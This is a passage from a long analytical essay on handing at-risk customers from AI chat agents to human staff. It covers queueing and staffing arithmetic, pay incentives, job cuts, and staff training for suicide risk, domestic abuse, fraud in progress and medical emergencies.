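Adding a sixth worker cuts the average wait by about three quarters, because the spare capacity doubles and the chance of finding everyone busy roughly halves. With eight staff, the average worker is idle half the time. This idle time lets customers get an answer in seconds, though a manager may see it as waste.

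If arrivals double to 24 an hour, eight staff can finish conversations only as fast as they arrive, so they never recover from a busy spell and the queue keeps growing. Nine staff would bring the average wait to about 13 minutes, and 13 staff would bring it back to 18 seconds. Twice the traffic therefore needs fewer than twice the staff, which favours one large team over several small ones.

Reducing false alarms can help more than hiring. If the AI agent asks a careful question as a second check, the 12 transfers an hour fall to about three. The original five staff could then keep the average wait under a minute, even if each remaining conversation took 40 minutes.

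### Customers who give up, and outages

Erlang C assumes that customers arrive at random and independently of one another, at a steady average rate. It also assumes that many conversations are short and a few are long, and that nobody hangs up.

Real customers sometimes hang up before anyone answers. Suppose the company has five staff and customers are willing to wait ten minutes on average, some much less and some much more. About 13% would leave without help, and because their leaving shortens the queue, the average wait would fall from 11 minutes to about 1.3. A company that reports only its average wait will therefore look better the more impatient its customers are.

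In chat, staff may not notice that someone has gone. In *Emotional Load in Service Systems*, a doctoral thesis on hospitals and contact centres, Altman (2021) estimates that 30% of customers who leave a chat do so without closing the window. Staff who open such a chat and get no reply will probably close it. But a customer who has taken an overdose may also stop typing, so silence after a safety handoff is a reason to try to reach the person by other means.

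During an outage, arrivals are no longer independent, because many customers have the same problem at once. If the company with eight staff gets 60 extra transfers within a few minutes, a customer who joins the end of that queue waits about two and a half hours, since the team finishes 24 conversations an hour. Ordinary transfers keep coming at 12 an hour, so the backlog takes about five hours to clear. An outage can also put more people in danger. If a bank's app stops working, for example, fraud victims can't block their own cards.

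Companies can plan for some surges, such as those during big promotions. Taobao, where Wang and colleagues ran their experiment, had about 38,000 service workers in 2024 and handled up to a million chats a day during such promotions. Companies can't schedule extra staff for an unexpected outage. But the AI agent can tell most customers what has happened and when the service should be back, and keep the human queue for people who need more than that.

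### How long each danger can wait

From 2027, California will require large companies to connect customers who ask for a person within fifteen minutes. That limit is quite reasonable for a billing dispute. Most billing disputes could wait until the next day, as long as the company doesn't add a late fee or cut off the service in the meantime.

When a customer is about to pay a fraudster, staff need to reach her before she confirms the payment, which may be only two or three minutes away. After that, they can only try to recover the money. A bank can gain time by holding the payment while she waits, which may protect her better than a faster queue.

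It is hard to know how quickly a person must reach a suicidal customer. Someone who has already taken an overdose needs an ambulance immediately. A man who says he won't need his phone after the weekend may have days, but he may also close the chat after a minute of silence, and the company may not get another chance to help him. A sensible aim is for a person to join within about a minute. The AI agent should keep talking to the customer until then and offer a crisis line if nobody has joined by that point, although crisis lines have queues too.

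These limits are judgements, and each company would have to set its own. It needs them because an average wait hides the people who wait longest. With six staff, the average wait is three minutes, but 17% of customers wait more than five. In the earlier chain of four steps, 70% of the customers whose danger the company had noticed reached a person. With a five-minute limit, five staff would reach 57% in time and six would reach 83%.

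### Priority queues, reserved staff and night cover

A priority queue lets urgent customers go ahead of the others. Staff finish their current conversations, and the first to become free takes the urgent case. Suppose two of the 12 transfers an hour are marked urgent and five people are on duty. The urgent customers would wait 2.6 minutes on average instead of 11, and the others would wait 12.8. During the outage, an urgent customer who joined behind the other 60 would wait under three minutes instead of two and a half hours.

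This is a very good trade-off, but it depends on using the label sparingly. If all 12 transfers are labeled urgent, everyone waits 11 minutes again. Most of the detector's alarms are false, so an alarm alone is not enough to justify the label. The label could depend on the second check or on a fact the software can verify, such as a large payment in progress.

In a small team, reserving a specialist for urgent cases can make matters worse. One specialist who gets two urgent cases an hour would be busy two thirds of the time, and urgent customers would wait 40 minutes on average. A second specialist would cut that wait to two and a half minutes, but the other three staff would get ten non-urgent transfers an hour and could finish only nine.

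A company can instead keep any one worker free for urgent cases, rather than assigning a particular person. When only one worker is free, routine customers wait so that this worker can take the next urgent case. With five staff, the team could accept at most about 10.4 routine transfers an hour. Ten arrive each hour, so the routine queue would become very long. With eight staff, the team could accept about 19 an hour, and the rule would add little to routine customers' waits.

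Night cover is expensive because small teams are inefficient. If one transfer an hour arrives at night, a single worker is busy only a third of the time, yet customers wait ten minutes on average and a fifth of them wait over 15. A second worker cuts the average to about 34 seconds, but each worker is then busy only a sixth of the time. Few companies will want to pay for that, although several could share a night team, or one company could combine its teams across time zones. A company with no night staff can still reduce the risk by stopping its AI agent from doing things at night that may need a human check, such as raising a bank transfer limit.

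### Callbacks

A callback moves work to a quieter hour without reducing it. In an outage, offering callbacks to people with billing questions keeps staff free for urgent cases. It also spares customers the wait, if the company does call. *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* argues that promising an eventual callback isn't enough when someone has asked for a person. That standard seems too strict for a disputed bill, but right for most kinds of danger.

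A callback is unsafe when the harm could happen before the call, as with a fraudulent payment, an overdose or a customer who can hardly breathe. It is also unsafe when the call itself could cause harm. If a woman's husband checks her call history, for example, a missed call, a voicemail or a text confirming the appointment could put her at risk. The company should ask her whether and when it is safe to call, and on which number, and should leave no message unless she has agreed to one.

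A customer who expects a call from her bank is also easier to defraud, because she may believe a fraudster who rings first. The bank can reduce this risk by keeping her in the chat or by telling her to ring the number on the back of her card.

A suicidal customer may not answer a callback, so it is a poor replacement for a live conversation. It can be useful as a check the day after one.

### Several chats at once

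A worker talks to one customer at a time on the phone but may have three conversations open in chat. A company can therefore shorten its chat queue without hiring anyone by giving each worker more chats at once.

Suppose the same five staff each handle two chats at once, so the team can hold ten conversations. Each conversation now takes 30 minutes instead of 20, because the worker keeps switching. The average wait in the queue falls from 11 minutes to about 46 seconds, which will look like a large improvement in the monthly report. But the average time from the transfer to the end of the conversation is still about 31 minutes, because customers now do much of their waiting during the chat.

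For some dangers, a quick first reply could still be better than a wait in the queue, even if later replies are slow. One early message, such as "don't send that payment", may be enough to prevent the loss. But a suicidal customer who gets a quick greeting and then long gaps between replies may be no better off than one still waiting in the queue.

*When More Is Less* (Goes, Ilk and colleagues, 2018) used server logs, chat transcripts and customer surveys from a large US service firm to study staff who handled several chats at once. Customers couldn't see how many other people a worker was serving. When workers took on more chats, customers waited longer for replies and had fewer of their problems solved, and both effects lowered satisfaction. The drop in solved problems matters more for safety because it suggests that divided attention makes the help worse as well as slower.

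An upset customer takes more work than a calm one, so the number of chats doesn't fully measure a worker's load. Altman measured this effect in 141,654 chats from an online contact centre, where workers served 2.3 customers at a time on average. Software scored the emotion in each customer message, and he compared the worker's reply times within the same conversation to remove the effect of lasting differences between customers, cases and workers. Replies took 4.2% longer after a negative message than after a neutral one, and one more open chat added 7.4% to the reply time.

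Negative customers also needed more exchanges. Replies in their conversations took 15.7 minutes in total, compared with 11.1 for neutral customers and 7.6 for positive ones. Altman calculated that a worker could serve 12.6 neutral customers an hour but 8.9 negative ones. These figures compare different conversations, so part of the gap may exist because customers with harder problems are angrier to begin with.

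Slow replies also upset customers, and their anger slows replies further. In Altman's fuller model, doubling the reply time made the next customer message more negative by about half a standard deviation. He also simulated a change from neutral to negative in 10% of messages, as might follow a product failure, and found that the expected wait rose by two minutes if staffing stayed the same.

The main analysis left out the slowest 5% of replies, which took more than about 27 minutes, but including them gave similar results. The software would count the polite man with the phone contract as an easy case, which is a more serious limitation for safety.

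The journal article *Do Customer Emotions Affect Agent Speed?* recommends that companies consider customers' emotions when they assign work to staff. For a safety handoff, a simple rule would probably help more than a sentiment score. When a worker accepts a handoff, the software would give her no new chats and move her other customers to colleagues. Each handoff would then take the place of two or three ordinary chats for perhaps half an hour, and the company would have to allow for this in its staffing.

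### Pay and targets

A worker who has time to help a customer can still lose money by doing so. Wang and colleagues report that Alibaba's workers, whose pay depended on the number of chats, earned the same in chats suitable for AI whether the AI agent finished the job or they took over. Taking over therefore meant extra work for no extra pay. The average chat lasted under eight minutes. Under that scheme, a chat with a frightened customer who needs forty minutes would take about five times as long and pay the same.

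Targets for call length create a similar pressure. Managers like them because shorter calls reduce waiting times at no cost to the company. According to the queueing formula, if five staff cut each conversation from 20 minutes to 17, the average wait falls from 11 minutes to under four, which is nearly as large a reduction as adding a sixth worker would achieve.

The California Chamber of Commerce used this point against the state's 15-minute limit. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* reports its argument that a fixed limit would push staff to end calls faster to reach the next person in the queue. The Chamber represents the businesses that have to comply, but with the same number of staff and calls, shorter waits do require shorter calls. A limit on waiting is only safe if the company meets it with enough staff, or at least exempts safety handoffs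 from its speed targets.

PYMNTS reports that Zendesk, which sells customer service software, no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. This removes one reason for companies to avoid handoffs, but it may give Zendesk a reason to want fewer of them.

### Companies that cut staff and hired them back

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. But according to *WIN*, a statement by the Finance Sector Union, which represented the staff, calls were rising, and the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. Within weeks the bank cancelled the cuts and apologised, ITPro reports.

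The union had an interest in its version, but the bank's own figure only weakly supports the cuts. Spread over 45 jobs, 2,000 calls a week come to about nine per job per working day, which is very few unless the calls were long or the jobs part-time. Using team leaders as reserves also has a less obvious drawback, because front-line staff who need their permission to act have to wait while the leaders answer calls.

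Not everyone returns when an employer reverses job cuts. Kathryn Sullivan, who had worked at the bank for 25 years and helped test the chatbot's answers, chose not to. A new recruit can replace her in the queueing formula's staff count but will need much longer to gain her experience.

Klarna, the other well-known case, had claimed that its AI did the work of about 700 customer service workers. In *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants you back*, Bussewitz (2026) reports that Klarna began recruiting people again in 2025, and that its chief executive acknowledged the company had relied too heavily on the chatbot to cut costs. She adds that it is hard to know how common such reversals are.

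The surveys are inconclusive. IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire Staff Quickly* reports that 32% of 2,000 US hiring managers said their organisation had cut a role mainly because of AI and later rehired for it. The managers came from many kinds of business, and Robert Half, a staffing firm that earns money when companies hire, ran the survey. The research firm Gartner (2026) found that only 20% of 321 customer service leaders had reduced staff because of AI. Its prediction that half of the companies that blamed AI for job cuts will rehire by 2027 shouldn't count as evidence.

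None of these sources reports how long customers waited during the cuts, or whether any came to harm. The effect on waiting times could be large, as suggested by the queueing example, in which customers wait nearly four times as long when a team goes from six people to five.

### Whether the remaining cases are harder

Most of Gartner's respondents kept headcount steady while serving more customers. The effect on staff depends on which conversations the AI agent takes over.

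Suppose a company gets 100 contacts an hour, of which 80 are routine and take four minutes each, while 20 are difficult and take 20 minutes each. That is 720 minutes of work, enough for 12 people. If an AI agent takes over all the routine contacts, staff handle 80% fewer conversations, but their work falls by only 44%, to 400 minutes, and the average conversation goes from about seven minutes to 20. A manager who cut the team in proportion to the number of contacts would leave two or three people to do the work of about seven.

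The evidence that staff now handle a harder mix of conversations is indirect. In another survey release, Gartner (2026) reported that 85% of customer service leaders were giving human staff more responsibilities as AI reduced the number of contacts and shifted work towards "higher-value tasks". This is how managers describe the change, not a measurement of the cases. Brooks Holtom, a professor of management whom Bussewitz interviewed, says that chatbots often have to pass on complaints that need someone who can read emotions and judge how severe a problem is. To show a harder mix directly, a company would have to compare the length, topic and risk of the conversations its staff handled before and after it introduced the AI agent.

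Leaving human staff with a harder mix of chats isn't necessarily bad for customers in danger. Alibaba's workers served their other customers slightly better once the AI agent took the standard chats, but they were allowed to keep the time it saved them. If a company instead uses that time to cut jobs or assign more chats to each worker, the customers who still need a person will get less of that person's attention.

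## Competence: training staff for suicide, abuse, fraud and medical risk

Someone who is very good at customer service can still handle a dangerous conversation badly. With each of the four customers described at the start, a sound service habit can do harm.

| Customer | Service habit | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The man cancelling his phone contract | Stick to the request and finish quickly | He leaves before anyone asks about the weekend |
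| The woman leaving the family plan | Confirm every change in writing | Her husband reads the confirmation |
| The pensioner raising her transfer limit | Believe the customer and do what she asks | The fraudster gets her savings |
| The customer with the faulty inhaler | Solve the stated problem first | He gets a refund while his breathing gets worse |

General training in helping vulnerable customers doesn't fully prepare staff for suicide risk. Fitch, Evans and Trend surveyed 1,573 debt collection staff at 27 UK organisations for *Vulnerability* (2017). 93% of the organisations used a standard protocol for customers who disclose illness or other difficulties. Even so, 25% of frontline staff were unsure what to do if a customer seemed likely to attempt suicide, and 37% felt they hadn't had enough training for it. One in four had spoken in the past year to at least one customer they seriously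 believed might die by suicide. Debt collectors probably speak to more customers in despair than a shop's chat team does, but the shop's staff are unlikely to be better prepared.

Even when they notice a problem, many staff hesitate to ask about it. According to the Money and Mental Health Policy Institute and Money Advice Trust's *Disclosure Guide 2* (2023), they worry about going too far and offending the customer, so they need their employer's permission to ask questions, as well as the skill to do so. In *When business is not usual*, Fitch (2021) writes that they also fear saying the wrong thing and making matters worse. He argues that they need to listen and take small actions, but don't have to become counsellors.

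### Suicide: the BLAKE steps

Fitch and his co-authors wrote a protocol called BLAKE (breathe, listen, ask, keep safe, end) for staff with no clinical training. Staff could use it, for example, when the AI agent transfers the man who wrote that he won't need his phone after the weekend.

Taking a breath gives the worker a moment to focus. The guide suggests using that moment to acknowledge what the customer has said, for instance by saying "I'm sorry you feel this way." This man hasn't said how he feels, so the worker might instead repeat his remark about the weekend and ask how he is doing. In chat, the worker should acknowledge the remark before pausing, because the man can't see whether the worker is thinking or has left.

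Listening means taking the remark seriously and working out how close the danger is. Warning signs include hopelessness, feeling trapped or like a burden, giving away possessions, and putting one's affairs in order, which could mean cancelling a phone contract. Bond (2026), in *Banks' role in suicide prevention*, gives "this is just too hard" as an example of a veiled remark that staff may find hard to interpret. She warns that banks may discover such remarks only when they review recorded calls or receive a complaint.

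Listening may also help in itself. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, interviewed in *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (Frances, 2025), describes suicidal thinking as a kind of tunnel vision in which escape from pain seems the only solution. She says people in that state don't realise that the urge will probably be weaker in a few days or even hours. A worker who keeps the man talking for forty minutes may therefore get him through part of the worst period. Fitch and colleagues note that a company's policy may tell staff to keep a suicidal customer talking, without denying his feelings or giving him advice.

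Next, the worker asks about anything still unclear. Fitch and colleagues recommend a plain question such as "are you thinking about suicide?" because a softer one, such as "do you want it all to end?", can get an ambiguous answer. If the customer says he is thinking about suicide, the worker asks whether he has a plan, where he is, whether he is alone, and whether he has taken alcohol, drugs or medication. A previous attempt also raises the risk. The worker asks about the plan to judge the danger and must never suggest or discuss ways of carrying it out.

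Many people fear that asking about suicide will plant the idea. *What is BLAKE?*, a staff guide from the British company Just, tries to correct this, but it puts the word "Myth" in front of the true statement that talking about suicidal thoughts doesn't make someone more likely to act on them. A nervous worker who glances at the page during a call could easily conclude the opposite. A company should test such a guide on staff under pressure before relying on it.

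How staff keep the customer safe depends on his answers. Fitch and colleagues tell staff to contact the emergency services if he is harming himself, has just done so or is about to. They should do the same if he can't respond, clearly intends to take his own life, or has a suicide plan in place. A colleague can make the call while the worker stays with him. The worker has to ask where he is, because he may not be at the address on his account. If the danger is less immediate, the options include contacting a friend, a relative, a doctor or a listening service. The worker should also tell him that any money problem can wait, if the company will keep that promise.

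Staff end the conversation by summarising what they and the customer have agreed and what will happen next. If the customer disconnects first, the guide tells staff to contact him again at once, and to call the emergency services if he seemed in imminent danger. If he has disclosed suicidal thoughts in writing, they should try to reach him by phone. Both rules suit the man with the phone contract, but a sudden call could be dangerous for the woman on the family plan. Staff therefore need to know which risk the customer faces before they follow a protocol.

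Protocols can also change as people copy them. Bond attributes BLAKE to the 2017 guide but gives the A as "acknowledge" instead of "ask", and the E as "escalate". "Escalate" is a useful reminder to get help, but losing "ask" is serious because a worker could follow every remaining step without finding out whether the customer is thinking about suicide.

The original guide suggests that only experienced specialists should ask about suicide when a customer hasn't mentioned it, and only if the company allows it. This restriction fits AI handoffs poorly, because a detector or an AI agent may flag customers who haven't mentioned suicide. Anyone who receives a safety handoff therefore needs the training and permission to ask.

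### How often crisis-line helpers asked

Fitch and colleagues didn't measure what happened to the customers in their survey, and no comparable trial of call-centre staff seems to exist. The best measurements come from crisis lines, where researchers have listened to live calls.

For *Comparing models of helper behavior to actual practice in telephone crisis intervention* (2007), Mishara and colleagues monitored 2,611 calls to 14 centres in a US suicide-prevention network. They found that helpers did not assess suicide risk systematically and that the quality of help varied greatly between centres. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020), a review of 33 studies, describes an analysis of 1,431 crisis calls from the same project in more detail. Helpers didn't ask 50.5% of callers whether they were thinking about suicide. In 15.6% of calls, they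 failed to meet minimum standards, for example by showing no empathy or respect. In four calls, the helper told the caller to go ahead and kill himself. In two others, the researchers started an emergency rescue themselves because the helper hadn't.

Some of the 50.5% may have brought up suicide without being asked or called about something else, so the figure doesn't mean that helpers missed half of the suicidal callers. The result is still worrying for a service whose number was 1-800-SUICIDE. A call-centre worker may not ask about suicide even if the context record notes "possible suicide risk".

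The same research linked a supportive approach and good contact with improvements in callers' mood. Each could contribute to the other, since it is easier to be warm towards a caller who is already calming down.

Later monitoring in California suggests that a centre's standards matter. Researchers listened to 241 calls at ten centres in 2014. Hoffberg and colleagues report that helpers asked about current suicidal thoughts in 77% of calls at centres in the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, the main US network, but in 52% at the others. In RAND's *Suicide Prevention Hotlines in California*, the share of callers at risk ranged from 3% to 57% between centres, which could explain part of the gap, since helpers who rarely meet a suicidal caller may stop asking. At most contact centres, the share would be at or below the bottom of that range.

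### The ASIST trial

Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training, or ASIST, is a two-day course with role-play. *Impact of Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training* (Gould, Cross and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial of the course at 17 Lifeline centres. The centres received the course in random order, so the researchers could compare counsellors who had taken it with those who hadn't. They monitored 1,507 calls from 1,410 suicidal people in 2008 and 2009. According to LivingWorks, the company that sells ASIST, the monitors didn't know what training each counsellor had received, and the counsellors didn't know that anyone was listening.

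By the end of the call, callers who spoke to ASIST-trained counsellors were more likely to seem less suicidal, less overwhelmed, less depressed and more hopeful than those who spoke to other counsellors. The largest effect was on suicidal feelings, with an odds ratio of 1.74. If 40% of callers had seemed less suicidal after talking to other counsellors, that ratio would correspond to about 54% after talking to ASIST-trained ones. The effect on depression was smaller, with an odds ratio of 1.31, and its confidence interval (1.01 to 1.71) only just excluded 1, which would mean no effect.

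ASIST-trained counsellors more often explored callers' reasons for living. According to a summary the State of Oregon (2014) sent to its ASIST trainers, the counsellors also kept callers on the line longer and talked more about friends and family who could help. Just's guide tells staff to remind customers of reasons to live, which is slightly different from exploring them. Telling a desperate customer that people need him may also make him feel guilty, whereas asking what has kept him going lets him give his own reason.

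The course didn't make counsellors more likely to ask about plans, intent or previous attempts. LivingWorks argues that the centres' ordinary training already covered these questions, and that risk assessment had no significant link with how callers felt afterwards. Both points could be true, but a caller's mood is a poor way to judge risk assessment. A question about pills may not make the caller feel better, but the answer may show that they need an ambulance. According to the Oregon summary, too many counsellors skipped such questions, whether or not they had taken the course.

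The trial compared one trained group with another, so it measured what ASIST adds to a crisis line's normal preparation. It relied on monitors' impressions of callers during the call and didn't establish whether fewer callers later attempted suicide. Hoffberg and colleagues rate its risk of bias as moderate, which makes it one of the stronger studies in a field where they rate about 80% of studies as having a high risk of bias.

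### From crisis lines to call centres

LivingWorks claims that the results should apply to all kinds of helper, and perhaps even more to people with no suicide training. This is possible because untrained staff have more to learn, but they also lack the experience that the counsellors in the trial could build on. LivingWorks also has a financial interest in the claim because it sells courses.

More experienced helpers seem to get better results. Hoffberg and colleagues describe a later study by Mishara's team in Quebec, in which risk increased during 5.4% of calls handled by helpers with at least 140 hours of call experience, compared with 12.2% for less experienced helpers. Callers kept to the safety agreement in 50.1% of cases with experienced helpers and 31.1% with less experienced ones. Weaker helpers may have left before reaching 140 hours, which would exaggerate the benefit of experience.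 Results did not clearly differ between paid and unpaid helpers.

Call-centre staff will struggle to get that much practice. In the survey by Fitch and colleagues, 1,226 frontline workers had 657 conversations in a year with customers they believed to be at serious risk, or about one for every two workers. The 347 specialists had 1,250, or 3.6 each. At 40 minutes a conversation, a specialist would need almost 60 years to reach 140 hours, and a frontline worker nearly 400. The comparison is slightly unfair because the Quebec helpers didn't spend all their hours with suicidal callers, but it shows why call-centre staff must get most of their practice from role-play.

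AI handoffs could change this by sending cases from thousands of chats to a few people. The detector in the earlier example caught about nine real cases in a ten-hour day. If five people split those cases equally, at 40 minutes per case, each person would pass 140 hours in about 117 working days. Not all of the cases would involve suicide, but staff would still get much more practice and be exposed to much more distress.

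Nearly all the crisis-line evidence comes from phone calls. Of the 33 studies in the review, only three reported outcomes for chat and none for text messages. In a Dutch study of 526 chats, 20.2% of people seemed to feel better afterwards and 33.1% did not. The researchers couldn't judge any change in suicidal ambivalence in almost two thirds of the chats because the information was missing. Chat workers can't hear crying, slurred speech or someone else in the room, so they have to ask about things that a phone call might reveal.

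Call-centre staff have one advantage over crisis volunteers, in that they can sometimes deal with the cause of a customer's distress. If a customer is desperate about a debt, someone with access to the account may be able to offer practical help that a listening service can't.

### Domestic abuse

The available material on domestic abuse is guidance rather than measured results. The UK government's *Debt management vulnerability toolkit for frontline debt management staff* refers public bodies to a separate toolkit on economic abuse, where an abuser controls someone's money or what they can buy. The advice below applies the same general principles to the woman on the family plan.

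A customer who is being abused may never use the word "abuse", so staff have to notice her worries about the call list and the post. On the phone, they might hear someone telling her what to say. In writing, a sudden change in her style could mean someone else is now using her phone.

The worker should first ask the customer, in a yes-or-no question, whether it is safe to talk. If it is, the worker should ask who else can see the account, the email address and this chat, and then how and when the company may contact her. If it isn't, the worker should drop the subject and return to something harmless, such as the price of a plan. Staff shouldn't press her for details or ask why she stays, because she knows much better than they do what will provoke her husband.

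Even if the worker handles the conversation well, the company's software can alert the husband. Many systems automatically email a transcript, a satisfaction survey or a notice that someone has removed a number. Before changing anything, the worker needs to know which of these messages will go out, and should tell the woman about any that the worker can't stop. A specialist should step in before the change if the husband is the account holder, the woman needs to hide a new address, or she says he tracks her phone.

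The person asking for help may also be the abuser. Suppose the husband contacts the company a week later, passes the security check because he knows his wife's date of birth and her mother's maiden name, and asks where the new SIM card went. He says he is worried about her. An ordinary service worker would want to help him, and an AI agent may describe him in its summary as a concerned relative. Training has to include this case, because a worker who practises only with victims learns to respond to distress by giving information. The worker should disclose nothing, including whether she has been in touch, and offer to pass on a message only if she has already agreed to that.

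If there is immediate danger, the worker should contact emergency services. Otherwise, the woman should set the pace. If the worker calls the police or her home, even with good intentions, her husband could find out that she has asked for help.

### Fraud in progress

The pensioner who has a fraudster posing as "the security team" on the other line may deny that anything is wrong. Fraudsters often coach their victims before a transfer. They may tell her that bank staff are involved in the theft and that she must say the money is for a new kitchen. An honest worker who asks whether she is sure can then seem to be involved too.

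Useful signs include urgency, secrecy, a new payee, a sudden need for a higher limit, and answers that sound rehearsed. None of them proves fraud, and a real kitchen also costs a lot. The worker can ask about things that the script may not cover:

- Is anyone on the phone with you now, or did someone ask you to contact us?
- Has anyone told you what to say if the bank asks questions?
- How did you get the account number you are paying?
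- Who is building the kitchen, and have they been to your house?

Standard warnings work badly here. If the worker asks, "Are you aware this could be a scam?", the customer only has to say yes, and the fraudster has probably told her to. Staff shouldn't call her foolish. They also shouldn't explain which answers would release the payment, because the fraudster may be listening.

Giving her a way to check for herself helps more. The worker can describe how this type of fraud usually works, including that the fraudster tells the victim to lie to the bank, so she can recognise it. Then the worker can ask her to end the other call and ring the number on the back of her card, ideally from a different phone. The handoff can also look suspicious, because a stranger has joined the chat to talk about her security, so the worker should stay in the bank's own app and never ask for a password or a code.

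Staff shouldn't treat a customer's denial as settling the matter when the facts of the payment suggest fraud. The worker should bring in a fraud specialist before the money leaves, while someone with the authority to hold the payment does so. A bank could test this training fairly easily by having actors play coached victims and counting how often staff stop the payment. Some actors should play customers making legitimate payments, or staff may learn to refuse everyone.

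### Medical emergencies

Medical emergencies require less conversational skill, but workers must be more willing to interrupt the conversation. They need to know that difficulty breathing, chest pain, sudden weakness on one side, a seizure, heavy bleeding or a possible poisoning means they should stop handling the refund and get medical help, even if they don't know what is wrong with the customer.

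She should ask where he is, whether anyone is with him, and whether he can call an ambulance himself. If he can't, a colleague should call one while she stays in touch with him. She shouldn't guess at a diagnosis, tell him it is probably nothing, or suggest another dose from a different inhaler. If his messages become confused or stop, she should treat that as a sign that he is getting worse.

Transferring a customer who needs an ambulance to an internal specialist would usually waste time, because the ambulance dispatcher has the relevant expertise. The guide by Fitch and colleagues lists losing consciousness as a reason to call 999, but the list was written for suicide and doesn't cover asthma or a stroke. A company could teach the basic signs of a medical emergency to all staff in an hour, including workers who never receive safety handoffs. It would then have to make clear that nobody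 will be in trouble for calling an ambulance that turns out to be unnecessary.

### Train everyone, or build a specialist team?

Many UK banks have specialist teams. Bond says these specialists have more training and can find individual solutions, and that their employers don't judge them by how long calls take. In the survey by Fitch and colleagues, 16% of specialists were unsure what to do about a suicidal customer, compared with 25% of frontline staff. But 39% of specialists felt insufficiently trained for this, slightly more than the 37% of frontline staff who did. Specialists see harder cases, which may make them more aware of what they don't know.

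The guide argues against having frontline staff only refer customers to specialists. Some companies have no specialists, and specialists often work shorter hours than other staff. Because the specialist team didn't work on Saturdays, one frontline worker in the survey took a call from a tearful man who said he feared for his life. In *Customers who are thinking about suicide* (2017), Fitch adds that people often disclose suicidal thoughts because they trust a particular person, and that a company can't transfer that trust as easily as a call.

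An extra transfer also adds a step to the chain. Suppose that frontline staff with basic training recognise the danger in 85% of the cases they receive and respond well in 60% of them. Specialists respond well in 85% of the cases that reach them, but only 80% of transfers to them succeed. If frontline staff do nothing except refer, the share of customers who get a good response is

0.85 × 0.80 × 0.85 ≈ 0.58,

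which is slightly worse than if the company had no specialists. Now suppose that frontline staff carry on helping whenever a transfer fails. They respond well to about 71% of the customers whose danger they recognise (0.60 ÷ 0.85), so the share becomes

0.85 × (0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.71) ≈ 0.70.

The figures are invented, but the combination will generally do better than either arrangement alone, as long as specialists handle the cases they get better than frontline staff would. *MATES in Construction*, a study of a suicide-prevention programme on Australian building sites, describes a similar system in which workers called Connectors stay with a person at risk until someone with ASIST or similar training is available. Remote sites, where trained people may be far away, must have workers who have taken ASIST.

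The combination also takes less staff time than training everyone fully. A contact centre with 200 workers would use 400 working days to put them all through a two-day course, but 140 to give them all a half-day course and 20 specialists two more days. SafeTALK, also from LivingWorks, takes four hours and concentrates on identifying people at risk and connecting them with help, according to *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Suicide Prevention Gatekeeper Trainings*. High staff turnover makes the two-day course for everyone even harder to justify, because the company has to keep repeating it.

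An AI agent can avoid the second transfer by sending a safety handoff straight to a specialist, but many of these handoffs would be false alarms. In the earlier example, specialists would receive about 12 customers an hour, only one of them in real danger, and might lose patience with the others well before a shift ends. Direct transfer makes more sense after a second check has cut the alarms to about three an hour. Frontline staff would still need basic training, because some customers will reach them without triggering an alarm.

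### Keeping the skills

Training fades if people don't use it. One debt collector in the survey asked for regular refreshers, complaining that staff were expected to remember everything from a single session. LivingWorks says the effect of ASIST didn't weaken over the two years of the Lifeline trial, but those counsellors could practise on every shift.

A short refresher may not be enough. *Systematic review and narrative synthesis of suicide prevention in high-schools and universities* includes a randomised trial of a course for school staff called QPR (question, persuade, refer). The course slightly increased staff's self-reported knowledge, and a 30-minute refresher several months later produced no significant further gain. Self-reports also don't show whether staff would ask a customer about suicide. To find that out, a company has to run practice chats in which someone playing a customer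 hints at suicidal thoughts, and see which staff ask.

In CrisisCrowd's 2023 survey, crisis counsellors said the training format they wanted most, and benefited from most, was listening to real calls and chats and discussing them in a group. A contact centre could do this every month with its own handoffs, including some that went badly, after removing customers' details. CrisisCrowd also recommends that counsellors always feel able to ask a shift supervisor urgent questions. In a contact centre, that requires a supervisor who knows the protocols and isn't also answering the phones.

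### Strain on the staff

A specialist debt collector told Fitch and colleagues about a call of almost an hour in which the customer pleaded with her not to leave. She stayed calm until she hung up, and then was shaking and close to tears. Others described taking one distressing call after another, or crying after talking to parents of seriously ill children. Among the specialists, 34% wanted better support when a customer's situation upset them, as did 27% of frontline staff.

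AI agents could make this worse if they leave staff with a harder mix of conversations. The guide warns that compassion fatigue and depression develop faster when workers handle many such customers and have little time to recover. This exhaustion is a safety problem because workers who can't bear another painful conversation are less likely to ask a question that might lead to one.

The guide recommends letting staff take a break immediately after a suicide disclosure, talk to a colleague or manager, and later review how the conversation went. It also recommends that employers remind staff that they aren't responsible for what a customer does. Breaks take up staff time, so other customers wait longer. In the earlier queueing example, five people handled 12 transfers an hour with an average wait of 11 minutes. If the person who takes the one real case each hour then rests for 15 minutes, the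 average wait rises to about 18 minutes. A sixth worker would bring it down to about four minutes. If a company promises breaks without hiring more people, its staff have to choose between taking a break and helping the next customer.

Rotation can spread the strain. Specialists might spend half of each week on ordinary work, though they would then take twice as long to build up experience. In the same example, they would reach 140 hours in about a year, and that delay seems reasonable if it keeps them in the job.

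*The experiences of 'Suicide Prevention Champions' in the UK National Health Service* describes two London mental health trusts that gave volunteer "suicide prevention champions" ASIST training followed by monthly meetings. A contact centre could also hold regular meetings to discuss cases and notice which staff are becoming exhausted.

Staff also rarely find out what happened. One collector in the survey spoke to a woman who had cut her wrist and turned down an ambulance. After the call, the collector and her managers decided to ring 999 anyway, but heard nothing more. Another worker, whose customer had taken pills, kept the customer talking until help was on its way, and learned the result only because the customer rang six months later to say thank you. The guide suggests that staff give the police a direct number when asking them to check on someone, so the police can report back.

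## Context: passing on the case so the customer need not repeat it

A trained worker with time to spare can still start badly if she sees only that a customer has joined her chat. She has to ask what is wrong, and the customer has to repeat what he just told the AI agent.

This takes time. In the earlier queueing example with five staff, two more minutes per customer would raise the average wait from 11 minutes to about 26, because the team has little spare capacity. A pensioner who is about to confirm a payment to a fraudster may also do so before the two minutes are up.

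The second account is also likely to be less complete, because people leave out what they think the company already knows. The woman on the family plan may tell the worker only that she wants her number removed. The worker would then have no way of knowing that she had left out her remark about the call list, which was the main sign of danger.

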